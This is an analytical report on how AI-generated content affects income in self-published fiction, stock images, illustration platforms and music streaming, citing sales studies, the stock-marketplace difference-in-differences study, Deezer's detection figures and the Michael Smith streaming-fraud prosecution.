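The researchers started with all the self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026 and removed every title whose sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, meaning it had hardly sold. They then drew a random sample in proportion to genre and release date, without looking at the contents. That left 14,419 novels with usable sales data, and they ran the full text of each through Pangram, chapter by chapter.

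| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The figures cover each book's pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. A book with more than 25 percent AI text earned about half as much as a book with none. But the AI-heavy books' share of all copies sold in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

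Chakrabarty and colleagues also tracked the whole sample. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. They take this as a sign of dilution.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the sample includes only books published since January 2023. Every book was new in the first quarter, but three years later the books ranged from new to three years old, and most novels sell best when they are new.

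Suppose publishers release 1,000 novels every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. A researcher who counts only novels released since the study began will find 1,000 titles earning $100,000 in the first quarter and 13,000 titles earning $340,000 in the thirteenth. Revenue per title falls from $100 to about $26, even though each new novel earns as much as earlier ones did at the same age.

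The same effect must account for a good part of the published figures, though how much can't be determined without knowing how fast these novels' sales fade. The starting point is also small. If the catalogue grew 38.3-fold to 14,419 books, only about 376 of them came out in the first quarter of 2023, or fewer than 50 per genre.

### Comparing books of the same age

A second calculation avoids this problem by giving every book the same amount of time, however old it is now. For each book that sold at least one copy, Chakrabarty and colleagues added up the revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days, then compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025.

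Revenue per title fell in six of eight genres. This could happen even if no human author earned less, because adding many AI books that sell poorly lowers the average. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only books with no AI text, and revenue per title fell in seven of the eight genres.

This is the best evidence so far that human authors earn less per book, but it has several weaknesses. Revenue per title rose in 2024, for both AI-heavy and human-written books, before falling in 2025. If AI books were steadily reducing human authors' sales, revenue per title should have fallen in 2024 too, because the share of AI books was growing throughout. Something else, such as a strong year for ebooks generally, must have outweighed their effect in 2024, and something else may have added to the fall in 2025.

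The group with no AI text may also contain AI books that the detector missed. The latest version of Pangram misses 0.14 percent of AI texts in tests, but an earlier version missed nearly all passages from models that researchers had fine-tuned on one author's work. Because an AI-heavy book earns about half as much as a human-written one, undetected AI books would have to make up 10 percent of the group to lower its average revenue by 5 percent. Missed books are therefore unlikely to explain a large fall in the group's average revenue, but they could explain a small one.

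The mix of human authors may also have changed. If more beginners published first novels in 2025 than in 2023, the average would fall even if no individual author earned less. Tracking the same authors over time would settle the question. Reimers and Waldfogel did that for ratings, but nobody has yet done it for revenue.

Chakrabarty and colleagues point to fantasy as evidence against a general market slump, which should have hit that genre too. In their combined genre of fantasy, supernatural and horror, revenue per title rose by 21 percent between the 2023 and 2025 releases, and by 35 percent for books with no AI text. It was also the genre that AI books reached latest and least.

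The exception fits dilution, but it is one genre out of eight, and a rise in fantasy's popularity would produce the same figures. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that genres differ in many ways and describe their comparisons as associations.

The study also compared genres month by month. Human-written books held about 88 percent of the top 25 places in the months and genres with the fewest AI-heavy books, and about 63 percent where AI-heavy books were most common. Some of that decline would happen even if buyers picked books at random, because AI books would take more of the top places as they became more common. The top 25 also includes only books in the sample, which leaves out most of Amazon's actual bestsellers.

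### Does Kindle Unlimited make the losses worse?

Kindle Unlimited should make dilution worse because it pays authors from a shared royalty pool. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared genres with many titles on Kindle Unlimited to genres with few, leaving out those in the middle. Human-written books outsold AI-heavy ones in both groups, but in the genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles, their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in share of copies and 8.4 points smaller in share of revenue.

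A difference between genres more likely comes from how subscribers choose books than from the payment pool. One fund covers every genre, so an AI romance lowers the payment for a page of a thriller as much as for a page of another romance. But a subscriber who pays about $12 a month can try an unknown author's novel at no extra charge and drop it after ten pages, whereas a buyer risks $4.99.

This data would not show a loss through the Kindle Unlimited pool. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate revenue by multiplying copies by price, and their panel does not separate purchases from Kindle Unlimited reading. If AI books lowered the payment per page by 10 percent, authors who depend on subscribers would earn 10 percent less from the same readers, but the calculated revenue would not change. Measuring that loss would require the size of the monthly fund and the total number of pages subscribers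 read, divided between AI and human-written books. Only Amazon could make that division for the whole catalogue.

### How volume pays

The romance novelist Coral Hart published 200 novels in a year, which sold an average of 250 copies each. Publishing so many books that sell so little can make sense because each one takes so little time to produce. Hart generated an entire book in 45 minutes while a New York Times reporter watched on a video call, according to 凤凰网's *AI生成的书卖不动，却让人类作者更穷了* ("AI-generated books don't sell, but they have made human authors poorer", 2026).

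At that speed, 200 novels take 150 hours, or about four working weeks. At $3.49 a copy, Hart would have made about $174,500. To earn as much at that price, a novelist who finishes four books a year would need to sell 12,500 copies of each. Hart's real income was probably lower, since some copies will have sold for less or gone to subscribers. Editing would add to the 150 hours. According to the article, she wrote the first 96 of her 216 novels without AI, which would leave about 120 written with it.

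Dilution hardly threatens Hart's way of working. If competition halved her sales to 125 copies a title, each novel would still bring in about $436, far more than it costs to make, and she could publish twice as many. An author who spends four months on a book cannot make up for lower sales that way, and Hart's additional books would be part of the reason that author's sales had dropped.

Frequent releases may also help a book get noticed. Hart told The Guardian that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish a new book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). She also said she knows authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. If so, some authors were already publishing in volume, and AI made that strategy affordable to anyone with a chatbot subscription.

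Most people who mass-produce AI books probably earn very little. In the January version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found 36 authors in eight subcategories who had published their first book in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50. The most prolific had 456 books with 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 had no ratings.

AI also did not make every user more productive. Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked 824 author names from the month of their first AI-heavy book, and only 311 released more books a month than before. Of the 385 that went on to release further AI-heavy books, 287 raised their monthly output, but this group includes only names that kept publishing.

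A few AI books are hits, and the biggest earners did not rely on volume, although Hart's numbers alone might suggest that AI books depend on it. The author name with the highest revenue from AI-heavy books took in $1.7 million from eight titles in a year, or more than $200,000 a title, before Amazon's cut.

### Do the successful AI books borrow more?

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for an explanation in the language of these hits, using their measure of rare expressions, which are phrases of at least five words found in hardly any other books. One example from an AI book is "The question circled his mind like a vulture."

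Such expressions covered 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning books with more than 25 percent AI text, compared with 37.7 percent in the 50 top-earning books with no AI text. The gap narrowed to 5.5 percentage points in the top 100 and 4.3 points in the top 200. Among the AI-heavy books, the share was 7.6 points higher for books with ten times the revenue, while among human-written books it did not clearly vary with revenue. But the evidence that these two relationships differ is only marginal (p = 0.063).

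Chakrabarty and colleagues stress that the measurement shows overlap with existing books in general and cannot be used to trace a passage to a particular one. Krass goes further than this allows in describing the result as a high degree of copying. Human-written bestsellers in the same genres score nearly as high, so most of the overlap seems to come from the way people write popular fiction. A set of 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes scored 19.1 percent.

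AI therefore adds a few percentage points to the phrase borrowing that genre writers already did. It is also unclear whether the borrowed phrases help the books sell. The better-selling AI books may come from producers who are good at imitating what romance readers like, with rare phrases from older romances as a by-product. Even so, the overlap may matter in lawsuits over whether AI companies could lawfully train on authors' work.

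### Do the two studies conflict?

Reimers and Waldfogel covered ebooks of all kinds, including cookbooks, computer manuals and titles from large publishers. Chakrabarty and colleagues covered self-published genre fiction, where a reader who wants another small-town romance has many similar ones to choose from. A fall in self-published romance writers' income could easily be too small to show up in an average over the whole store.

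Their accounts of the bestsellers are also compatible. Reimers and Waldfogel found that each month's most popular releases are no more popular than they used to be, but this doesn't show who wrote them. If an AI novel pushes a human-written one from 50th place to 51st, the 50th-place book can have as many ratings as before even though the human author has lost readers.

The economists' own model in fact implies that human authors have lost some sales. In a nested logit like theirs, human-written books sell

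(human share of all sales)^σ

times what they would have sold if there were no AI books, as long as people still turn down most of their chances to buy. With a human share of 88 percent in 2025 and σ at 0.443, that comes to about 0.95, a loss of roughly 5 percent. For σ between 0.25 and 0.75, the loss is between 3 and 9 percent. This follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement, but it shows that a real loss can coexist with a gain for readers. A loss of 5 percent would also be hard to spot in projected ratings, which track sales only loosely.

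The same formula gives a larger loss for genre fiction. AI-heavy books made up about 20 percent of copies sold in the sample by mid-2026, which implies a loss of about 9 percent for the other books at σ = 0.443. If readers switch between genre novels more easily than between books in general, so that σ is nearer 0.75, the loss is about 15 percent. The sample leaves out older novels, many of which still sell and almost none of which contain AI text, so both figures are probably too high for genre fiction as a whole.

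Both teams measured individual books, but an author's income depends on the total from all their books. An author who publishes twice as many titles with AI's help can earn more even if each title earns 15 percent less. An author who writes without AI at the same pace as before can't make up the loss this way. The stable output of non-AI books suggests that most of these authors have kept writing so far, perhaps because many of them never wrote mainly for the money.

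## What happened to human artists when a stock-image marketplace admitted AI images?

Human artists sold roughly 30 percent fewer images in the markets that the marketplace opened to AI, although total sales there rose. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the book data, because the marketplace kept AI images out of some markets, which can serve as a comparison. AI text reached every genre of fiction, so a change in readers' tastes could explain part of authors' losses.

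Stock images are ready-made photographs and illustrations that businesses and journalists license for things like articles and brochures. Goldberg and Lam studied one of the largest stock-image marketplaces, which they do not name. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. Every image costs the same, and the artist receives 33 percent of the price. On a $30 plan for ten images, the artist receives about $1 for each image a buyer uses.

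In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Artists had to label their AI images. The marketplace still refused AI images for editorial use, meaning images that show real brands or illustrate the news, mainly because of copyright concerns.

### How the comparison works

Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a separate small market. They collected 1,841 narrow keywords, covering about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. Of the keywords, 395 were brands such as Starbucks or Chanel, where almost every image is editorial and AI images could not enter. The rest, such as "tennis ball", were exposed to AI. Before the change, the average exposed market received 37 new images a month from about ten artists, and eight of the images sold.

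Comparing the exposed markets before and after the change would not be enough, since demand for images might have risen or fallen anyway. The method called difference-in-differences uses the brand markets to estimate what would have happened without AI:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose uploads to an exposed market rise from 40 a month to 70, while uploads to a brand market rise from 40 to 45. Without AI, the exposed market would presumably also have gained about five images a month, so the effect of AI is about 25 a month.

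This comparison is valid only if the two groups' uploads and sales would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but they did move mostly in parallel in the year before the announcement.

The comparison also assumes that AI did not affect the comparison markets. If a photographer gave up on tennis balls and started photographing Starbucks cafés, uploads in the comparison group would rise and the loss in the exposed group would look too large. Goldberg and Lam therefore repeated the comparison, choosing brand markets by how little their images resembled those in each exposed market. Uploads of human-made images still fell, by about 13 percent.

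Other changes that affected only the exposed markets are harder to rule out. By late 2022 anyone could use image generators such as Midjourney, which can produce a picture of a tennis ball but not a genuine news photograph of a Tesla factory. Some of the human artists' lost sales may therefore be due to buyers who made their own pictures. Goldberg and Lam think this unlikely, because buyers come to the marketplace for reliable sourcing and clear copyright. But this explanation has since become more plausible. Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, relays a report that Adobe's image generator, Firefly, is taking business from the company's own stock-image library.

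### What the marketplace gained and human artists lost

The table shows the estimated change in the exposed markets relative to the brand markets. The second column comes from the 2025 paper and covers the seventh month after the announcement onward. The third comes from the abstract of a revised version, Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| Monthly outcome | Goldberg and Lam | Goldberg |
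|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists uploading non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| All images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Non-AI images sold | −32% | −28% |

Some accounts give smaller increases. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) and the introduction to the paper itself both give increases of 78 percent in new images and 39 percent in sales. Those figures are changes in logarithms read as percentages, which understates large increases. A logarithmic change of 0.786 is a rise of 119 percent.

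Total sales rose in every version of the estimate, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain. When Goldberg and Lam compared only markets that had looked alike beforehand, sales rose by about 26 percent. When they changed their assumption about how soon after upload an image sells, sales rose by only 13 percent. Most estimates of the loss to human artists lie between 28 and 41 percent, but the loss is only about 15 percent in the version that uses the least similar brand markets.

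"Sales" here means the number of images that sold at least once, since the researchers could see whether an image had ever sold but not how often. This measure would rise if buyers downloaded the same number of images but spread their choices over a larger selection. Goldberg and Lam argue that most images sell only once, because buyers want pictures that nobody else has used. Even if they are right, more downloads may not bring the marketplace more revenue, because subscribers pay by the month.

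Quality and variety are harder to measure. To estimate quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell. By this measure, new images improved by about 1 percent. Goldberg gives a higher figure of 10 percent overall, with 2 percent for human-made images. The average quality of human-made images probably rose because weaker artists left.

The two versions differ more on variety. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam concluded that AI images made the selection more varied, though human-made images became slightly less varied. Goldberg now finds that human artists have moved into niches and that AI images cluster around similar content, which may limit their value to buyers because extra near-identical pictures add little.

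### Fewer sales, fewer images or fewer artists?

Human artists lost sales both because they offered fewer images and because each image was less likely to sell. In the 2025 figures, a 20 percent fall in human-made images accounts for a little more than half of the 32 percent fall in their sales. The rest comes from a drop of about 15 percent in sales per image, which is the same in the revised figures.

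The number of active human artists fell by 22 percent and the number of images they uploaded fell by 20 percent, so the remaining artists uploaded about as much as before on average. Their average sales fell by about 12 percent according to the 2025 estimates and stayed about the same according to the 2026 ones. Even if the average did not change, the remaining artists may have sold less than before. If the artists who left were the ones who sold least, their departure alone would have raised the average.

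It is unclear how many of the missing artists lost their livelihood, because those who switched entirely to AI or took their photographs to another marketplace also count as having left. But not all the missing artists were marginal sellers, since human sales became noticeably more concentrated among fewer artists.

Some artists also stopped uploading before AI images could have taken their sales. In the six months between the announcement and the new policy, the number of human-made images fell by about 14 percent and the number of active human artists by 16 percent. Artists complained on the marketplace's forums during those months, and one asked "how can we compete?" Those who stopped uploading were presumably protesting or reacting to the competition they expected.

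### When buyers gain and artists lose

Goldberg and Lam built a simple model to work out when AI images help buyers. Each buyer who searches looks at one image at random and buys it if it suits. The chance that it suits is the match rate. More people bother to search when the average match rate is high and when there is more to choose from. Total sales are then:

buyers × average match rate × (average match rate + β × share of potential producers who enter)

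The expression in brackets is the share of buyers who search, and β is how much they value a large selection.

This example has 1,000 buyers and β equal to 1. Before AI, 20 percent of potential producers are in the market and the match rate is 25 percent, close to the 24 percent of new images that sold in the exposed markets. At those values, 45 percent of buyers search and about 113 images sell.

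Suppose AI then lowers costs so far that 40 percent of producers enter, 16 percent making images by hand and 24 percent using AI. If AI images suit buyers as often as human ones do, 65 percent of buyers search and about 163 images sell. Human artists sell only 65 of them because most searches now land on an AI image, an effect called crowding out. Congestion has also lowered each seller's chance of a sale, since the number of producers has doubled while sales have not.

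If AI images suit buyers only 10 percent of the time, the average match rate drops to 16 percent and total sales fall to about 90. The selection is larger, but some buyers stay away because so much of it doesn't suit them. In this example, total sales rise only if the match rate for AI images is above about 15 percent.

Buyers gain and human artists lose when AI is cheap enough to attract many new producers and its images are good enough that the wider choice outweighs any fall in the average match rate. This can happen even if AI images are worse than human ones. If they were much better, every remaining seller's chance of a sale could rise, but human artists would probably disappear from the market.

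On this evidence, the marketplace fits the middle case. Total sales rose, so clutter did not drive buyers away. But the share of new images that sold fell by 4.8 percentage points, so AI images were not good enough to raise everyone's chances of making a sale.

Human artists' sales fell by about 23 percent in small markets and 38 percent in large ones. Goldberg and Lam nevertheless warn that niche markets are at particular risk, because AI images increased most there and each human image's chance of selling fell further.

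### Other creative markets

In most other studies, artists also published less after AI arrived, but some of them were hiding their work rather than making less of it. On 11 November 2022 the art site DeviantArt launched an image generator and included its members' art in the training data by default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared digital artists on the site with makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whose work AI can't easily replace. None of the artists in the comparison used AI. The digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works, but those who also used Instagram posted as much there as before.

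Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, found the same pattern on Unsplash, a site for free stock photographs. In 2020 the site released 25,000 of its photographs as a dataset for commercial uses, including AI training. Photographers whose pictures were included became more likely to leave, and those who stayed cut their uploads by about 40 percent, but only on Unsplash. The cuts began before good image generators existed, so lost sales to AI images cannot have triggered them. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* describes a study in which creators became less active on a platform that launched an AI tool and more active on one that banned AI art.

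Competition has a separate effect, according to Kim, Jin and Lee's *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026). They studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, after the subscription service NovelAI released an image generator in October 2022. The generator was much better at single illustrations than at comics, whose characters must look the same from panel to panel. Within a month, AI-generated work made up about 22 percent of new illustrations and 4 percent of new comics.

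Illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists. The cut was 14.3 percent among those who linked to shops or paid subscriptions and about 15 percent among the most productive 1 percent. The less productive half posted about 7 percent more. Bookmarks per illustration, the site's best measure of viewers' interest, fell by 28.5 to 32.4 percent, and the drop tended to be larger for franchises where AI images were more common, such as the video game Genshin Impact. Few established artists could make up for this by using AI themselves, since fewer than 0.5 percent adopted it as their main tool. New arrivals produced almost 90 percent of the AI illustrations.

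Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a Chinese platform where customers commission pictures from freelance artists and prices can change. Days after NovelAI's release, hackers leaked its model, and anyone could make anime pictures at home for free. Relative to wallpaper commissions, the price of anime character commissions fell by 64 percent, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent.

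Those figures are consistent with one another if they are changes in logarithms, which would mean that prices fell by 47 percent, orders rose by 235 percent and revenue rose by 75 percent. They cannot all be ordinary percentages, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36 percent of the price would reduce revenue by a fifth. Artists who had joined before the leak received 97 percent of later orders, but some of them may have used the leaked model. The growth came from cheap personal orders, and the comparison covers only one type of picture on each side and only a few months.

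### What carries over to books, music and apps

Of the three markets, books are the most like stock images. Both are sold by the copy at a price that doesn't depend on how many other works are on sale, so new buyers can make up for some of the sales that human creators lose. The stock-image estimates also make it more plausible that AI caused part of the fall in revenue per human-written novel. But readers need hours to find out whether a novel suits them, while an image buyer can scroll through hundreds of thumbnails in a few minutes. The stock marketplace also checks every submission by hand and blocks the accounts of artists who fail to label AI images. A bookstore that does neither is more likely to drive readers away with its selection.

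Most music services divide a shared royalty pool, so extra plays of AI tracks don't by themselves bring in more money for artists. Listeners also seem to care more than image buyers about who made the work. In an experiment described in ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), people were on average more inclined to replay AI songs than human ones, but disclosure made them less inclined to replay the AI songs and lowered what they would pay. Buyers on the stock marketplace saw the labels and bought AI images anyway. These made up 36 percent of new images in the exposed markets and sold well enough to raise total sales. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), AI tracks were about 44 percent of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer but less than 3 percent of its streams.

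Few stock images become hits. About 73 percent of the images in the sample had never sold, and buyers who want an unused picture spread their purchases widely, which leaves plenty of room for newcomers. In books, music and apps, a few titles earn most of the money, so ordinary AI works may take less from the most successful creators there than they did from photographers.

These results offer little guidance on direct copies, such as app clones. The AI images were substitutes competing for the same search terms, and the marketplace barred AI from the brand markets, where a copy could have traded on a famous name. App buyers also often search for a particular app by name, while image buyers search for a subject.

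## How do AI tracks that few people play take money from musicians?

AI tracks that few people play take money from musicians mainly through artificial streams. Bots can play a track as often as their owner likes, even if it has few human listeners, and whatever a service pays for those plays comes out of the shared royalty pool. The French streaming service Deezer doesn't pay for the fake plays it detects on AI tracks, but its figures imply that if it did, musicians there would lose roughly 1 to 3 percent of their royalties. Genuine listening to AI music seems to cost them less than that so far.

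### How fake plays lower everyone's pay

Streaming services set aside a percentage of their revenue for royalties. Songwriters and publishers share one pool, and performers and record companies share another, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the indictment in the first American prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. Both pools work the same way. If the pool is R, all tracks together have S streams, and an artist has s of them, the artist receives:

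R × s/S

Bots then add F artificial streams, which raise the total number of streams but bring in very little extra revenue. The artist now receives R × s/(S + F), which is lower by the fraction:

F/(S + F)

Suppose the pool is $1 million and there are 250 million genuine streams. An artist with one million streams receives $4,000. If bots add five million streams, the same artist receives about $3,922, or nearly 2 percent less. Every other artist loses the same share, however popular they are, and the owner of the bots collects the combined loss, about $19,600.

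The fraud is profitable because a subscription costs the same however much music the subscriber plays. Someone who listens for an hour a day plays perhaps 500 songs a month, but a bot can play songs day and night. Michael Smith, the defendant in the American case, calculated in October 2017 that each of his accounts could play about 636 songs a day. At his estimate of half a cent per play, each account would bring in about $95 a month and cost at most around $10.

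### How Michael Smith took millions

Smith, a musician from North Carolina, started the fraud in 2017 without AI. He bought thousands of email addresses and used them to open streaming accounts under invented names, with hired helpers doing the data entry. He usually chose family plans, which cost less per user. Services look for many accounts that pay with the same card, according to CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud*. So Smith got debit cards in dozens of fake names from a Manhattan company by claiming they belonged to his employees.

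He ran the accounts on rented cloud computers, each with several browser tabs open, and used small programs to keep the music playing. He also disguised the accounts' internet connections so they wouldn't all appear to come from his home. In the 2017 calculation, he had 1,040 accounts, which could produce 661,440 plays a day, worth about $1.2 million a year. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts.

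Smith's own catalogue was too small for so many plays. Spread over 100 songs, 661,440 daily plays come to about 6,600 each, which looks suspicious for an unknown musician, but over 10,000 songs they come to 66 each. In October 2018, Smith wrote to two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". He had already tried using a music publicist's catalogue and offering fake plays to other musicians for a fee, but neither gave him enough songs.

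In 2018 Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter. Under a contract from February 2019, the company supplied 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month and Smith owned the rights. He paid the company $2,000 a month or 15 percent of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, a song cost him between 20 cents and $2.

The files arrived with random letters and numbers for names, so Smith generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball" to pass the songs off as the work of real musicians. The chief executive told him they were making "instant music", not music. That hardly mattered, because the listeners were bots. AI was useful to Smith because it supplied many songs, which even the crude generators of 2018 could do.

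By June 2019 the songs had 88 million plays and were earning about $110,000 a month, of which the executive and the promoter each received 10 percent. In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than four billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* reports that prosecutors cited April 2023, when his songs had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music. That was nearly nine times as many as Taylor Swift's whole catalogue. The comparison may cover only plays from family plans, since nine million a month seems far too few for Swift.

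Several companies suspected Smith long before then. One distributor flagged a song of his in March 2018, and that October it told him it would remove all his releases because several stores had reported abuse. In March 2019 a streaming service accused him of fraud through another distributor. Smith denied the accusations each time and carried on. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects some streaming royalties for American songwriters, stopped paying him. His representatives replied that he had written the songs himself.

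Prosecutors charged him in September 2024, alleging he had taken more than $10 million. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. He also agreed to forfeit just over $8 million. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

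Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years in prison, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). Smith's lawyers argued against prison partly by saying the scheme had hardly affected any artist or songwriter, which the prosecution and music industry groups disputed.

The lawyers had a point about individual musicians. Smith's $12 million over about five years comes to $2.4 million a year, while the record industry earned about $19 billion from streaming worldwide in 2023. A musician who made $50,000 a year from streaming would have lost about $6 a year to him. But the total was millions of dollars, and many other people run similar schemes. Musicians have little reason to look for a $6 loss, so only the services, distributors and collecting societies are in a position to notice it.

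For most of those years, Smith had little reason to fear anything worse than a distributor dropping him, and then he could find another. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encourages such fraud. Smith's conviction was the first for streaming fraud in the United States, although Danish courts had already convicted someone.

Fraudsters now use music generators in the same way. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, they upload huge numbers of AI songs and play each one only a few thousand times, which earns royalties without attracting attention.

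### Half of the uploads, a few percent of the plays

Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI music. In January 2025 it introduced software that detects recordings made entirely by AI, including those from the popular generators Suno and Udio. It has sold the software to other music companies since January 2026, so it benefits commercially if people believe that AI music is a serious problem and that its detector works well. Its figures also cover only its own streaming service, which is fairly small.

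AI tracks made up about 10 percent of daily uploads to Deezer in January 2025 and 18 percent that April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026) gives the company's figures for January 2026, and VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams* gives those for April 2026. Deezer's press release of 21 July, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), gives the June 2026 figures. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

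| Month | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

AI uploads more than quadrupled in 14 months while other uploads hardly changed, so AI accounts for almost all the growth in uploads. Reimers and Waldfogel found the same for ebooks. The Next Web reports that AI tracks were more than half of all uploads in June, but Deezer says only that they passed 50 percent on peak days, so the average for the month may have been slightly lower.

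Deezer says its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human recordings. At 90,000 human tracks a day, it would wrongly flag fewer than nine. If those rates are right, detector errors hardly affect the table. The more important limitation is that the count covers only fully AI-generated tracks, so it may leave out songs with an AI voice over a human band.

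Despite all these uploads, AI tracks receive only 1 to 3 percent of the streams on Deezer. Comparing their shares of uploads and streams is a little unfair to AI music, because people mostly listen to songs released in earlier years, so new human-made tracks also receive a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. It would be better to compare AI and human tracks released in the same month, but Deezer has not published that comparison. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which lowers their share of streams further.

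Up to 85 percent of the AI tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent of streams across the whole catalogue. Deezer concludes that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. But the figure measures plays, and a few people with bots could account for nearly all the fake ones. Most of the tracks may still come from hobbyists who made a song in a few minutes and never found an audience.

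### What the fake plays would cost if Deezer paid for them

AI tracks get between 1 and 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and 85 percent of those streams are fraudulent, so fake plays of AI tracks make up between 0.85 and 2.55 percent of all streams. This is the fraction F/(S + F) from the formula. If Deezer paid for these plays, every other artist would lose that share of their Deezer income. A musician who earns €1,000 a year from Deezer would lose about €9 to €26.

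AI tracks account for roughly a tenth to a third of all fraud on the service, if 8 percent of all streams are fraudulent and 0.85 to 2.55 percent are fraudulent plays of AI tracks. As Cooke points out, people also pay for fake plays to make a track look more popular than it is, and musicians can do that with songs they recorded themselves. If Deezer refused every AI upload, at least two-thirds of the fraud would remain, and some fraudsters would presumably switch to human recordings.

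These estimates are rough because the figures cover different periods. The 1 to 3 percent figure is for the first half of 2026, and NE Herald's *Shocking shift 44 pct of tracks on Deezer are AI generated* gives the same range for April. The 85 and 8 percent figures are for 2025. If AI tracks had a smaller share of streams in 2025, they also had a smaller share of that year's fraud. And "up to 85 percent" may describe the worst month, in which case the usual loss would be lower.

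Undetected fraud would push the estimates up. Deezer counts fake plays as genuine unless it detects them, and fraudsters like Smith spread their plays over many songs to avoid detection. Some of the apparently honest plays of AI tracks, and of other music, are probably fake. Deezer pays for these plays, so musicians lose money to them.

It is hard to tell how much other services pay out for fake plays. Distributors usually deliver the same tracks to all the large services, so AI's share of uploads is probably similar elsewhere, but the share of fake plays that get through depends on each service's checks. According to the law firm Venable (2026), Spotify has reported removing more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months. That is over 200,000 a day, more than Deezer's total daily uploads, so the count must include many older tracks or use a much broader definition of spam. It also does not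 show how much those tracks had earned.

### AI music with real listeners

When a real person plays an AI track, there is no fraud, and the service should pay for the play. Human musicians as a group still lose a share of the pool equal to AI music's share of paid plays, unless AI music also brings in new subscribers, whose fees would make the pool bigger.

AI tracks receive 1 to 3 percent of all streams on Deezer. If 85 percent of those streams are fraudulent, honest plays of AI tracks make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. A musician who earns €1,000 a year from Deezer would lose about €1.50 to €4.50 to these plays. If the true fraud rate is lower, honest plays are a larger share, but they cannot exceed the 1 to 3 percent that all AI tracks receive.

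Some AI acts have much larger audiences than this average suggests. The Velvet Sundown, a rock band that turned out to be an AI project, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025. If each listener played three songs a month and a play earned 0.3 cents, as Smith's did, the project would have made about $9,000 a month. In 2019, Smith was making twelve times as much with bots.

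In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country music downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales can be enough to top it. "I Run" by Haven was a bigger hit, but many of its listeners thought they were hearing Jorja Smith, so its success is poor evidence that they wanted an AI singer.

AI songs evidently still reach the charts in 2026, since Deezer says Billboard uses its detector to identify AI-generated songs on its charts. But a chart position shows only that one song was popular for a while. The AI share of streams on Deezer is better evidence of how much people listen to AI music in general, although Deezer lowers that share by not recommending AI music.

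Listeners could probably get used to AI music without noticing. In November 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, and 97 percent failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, random guessing would have produced a pass rate of 12.5 percent, so the respondents did worse than chance, perhaps because they took convincing AI songs for human ones. This was a single test with only three songs, but it suggests that sound quality no longer keeps people from listening to AI music. Knowing that a song is AI-made can still put them off, as the replay experiment reported by ProMarket found.

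### Forecasts of lost income

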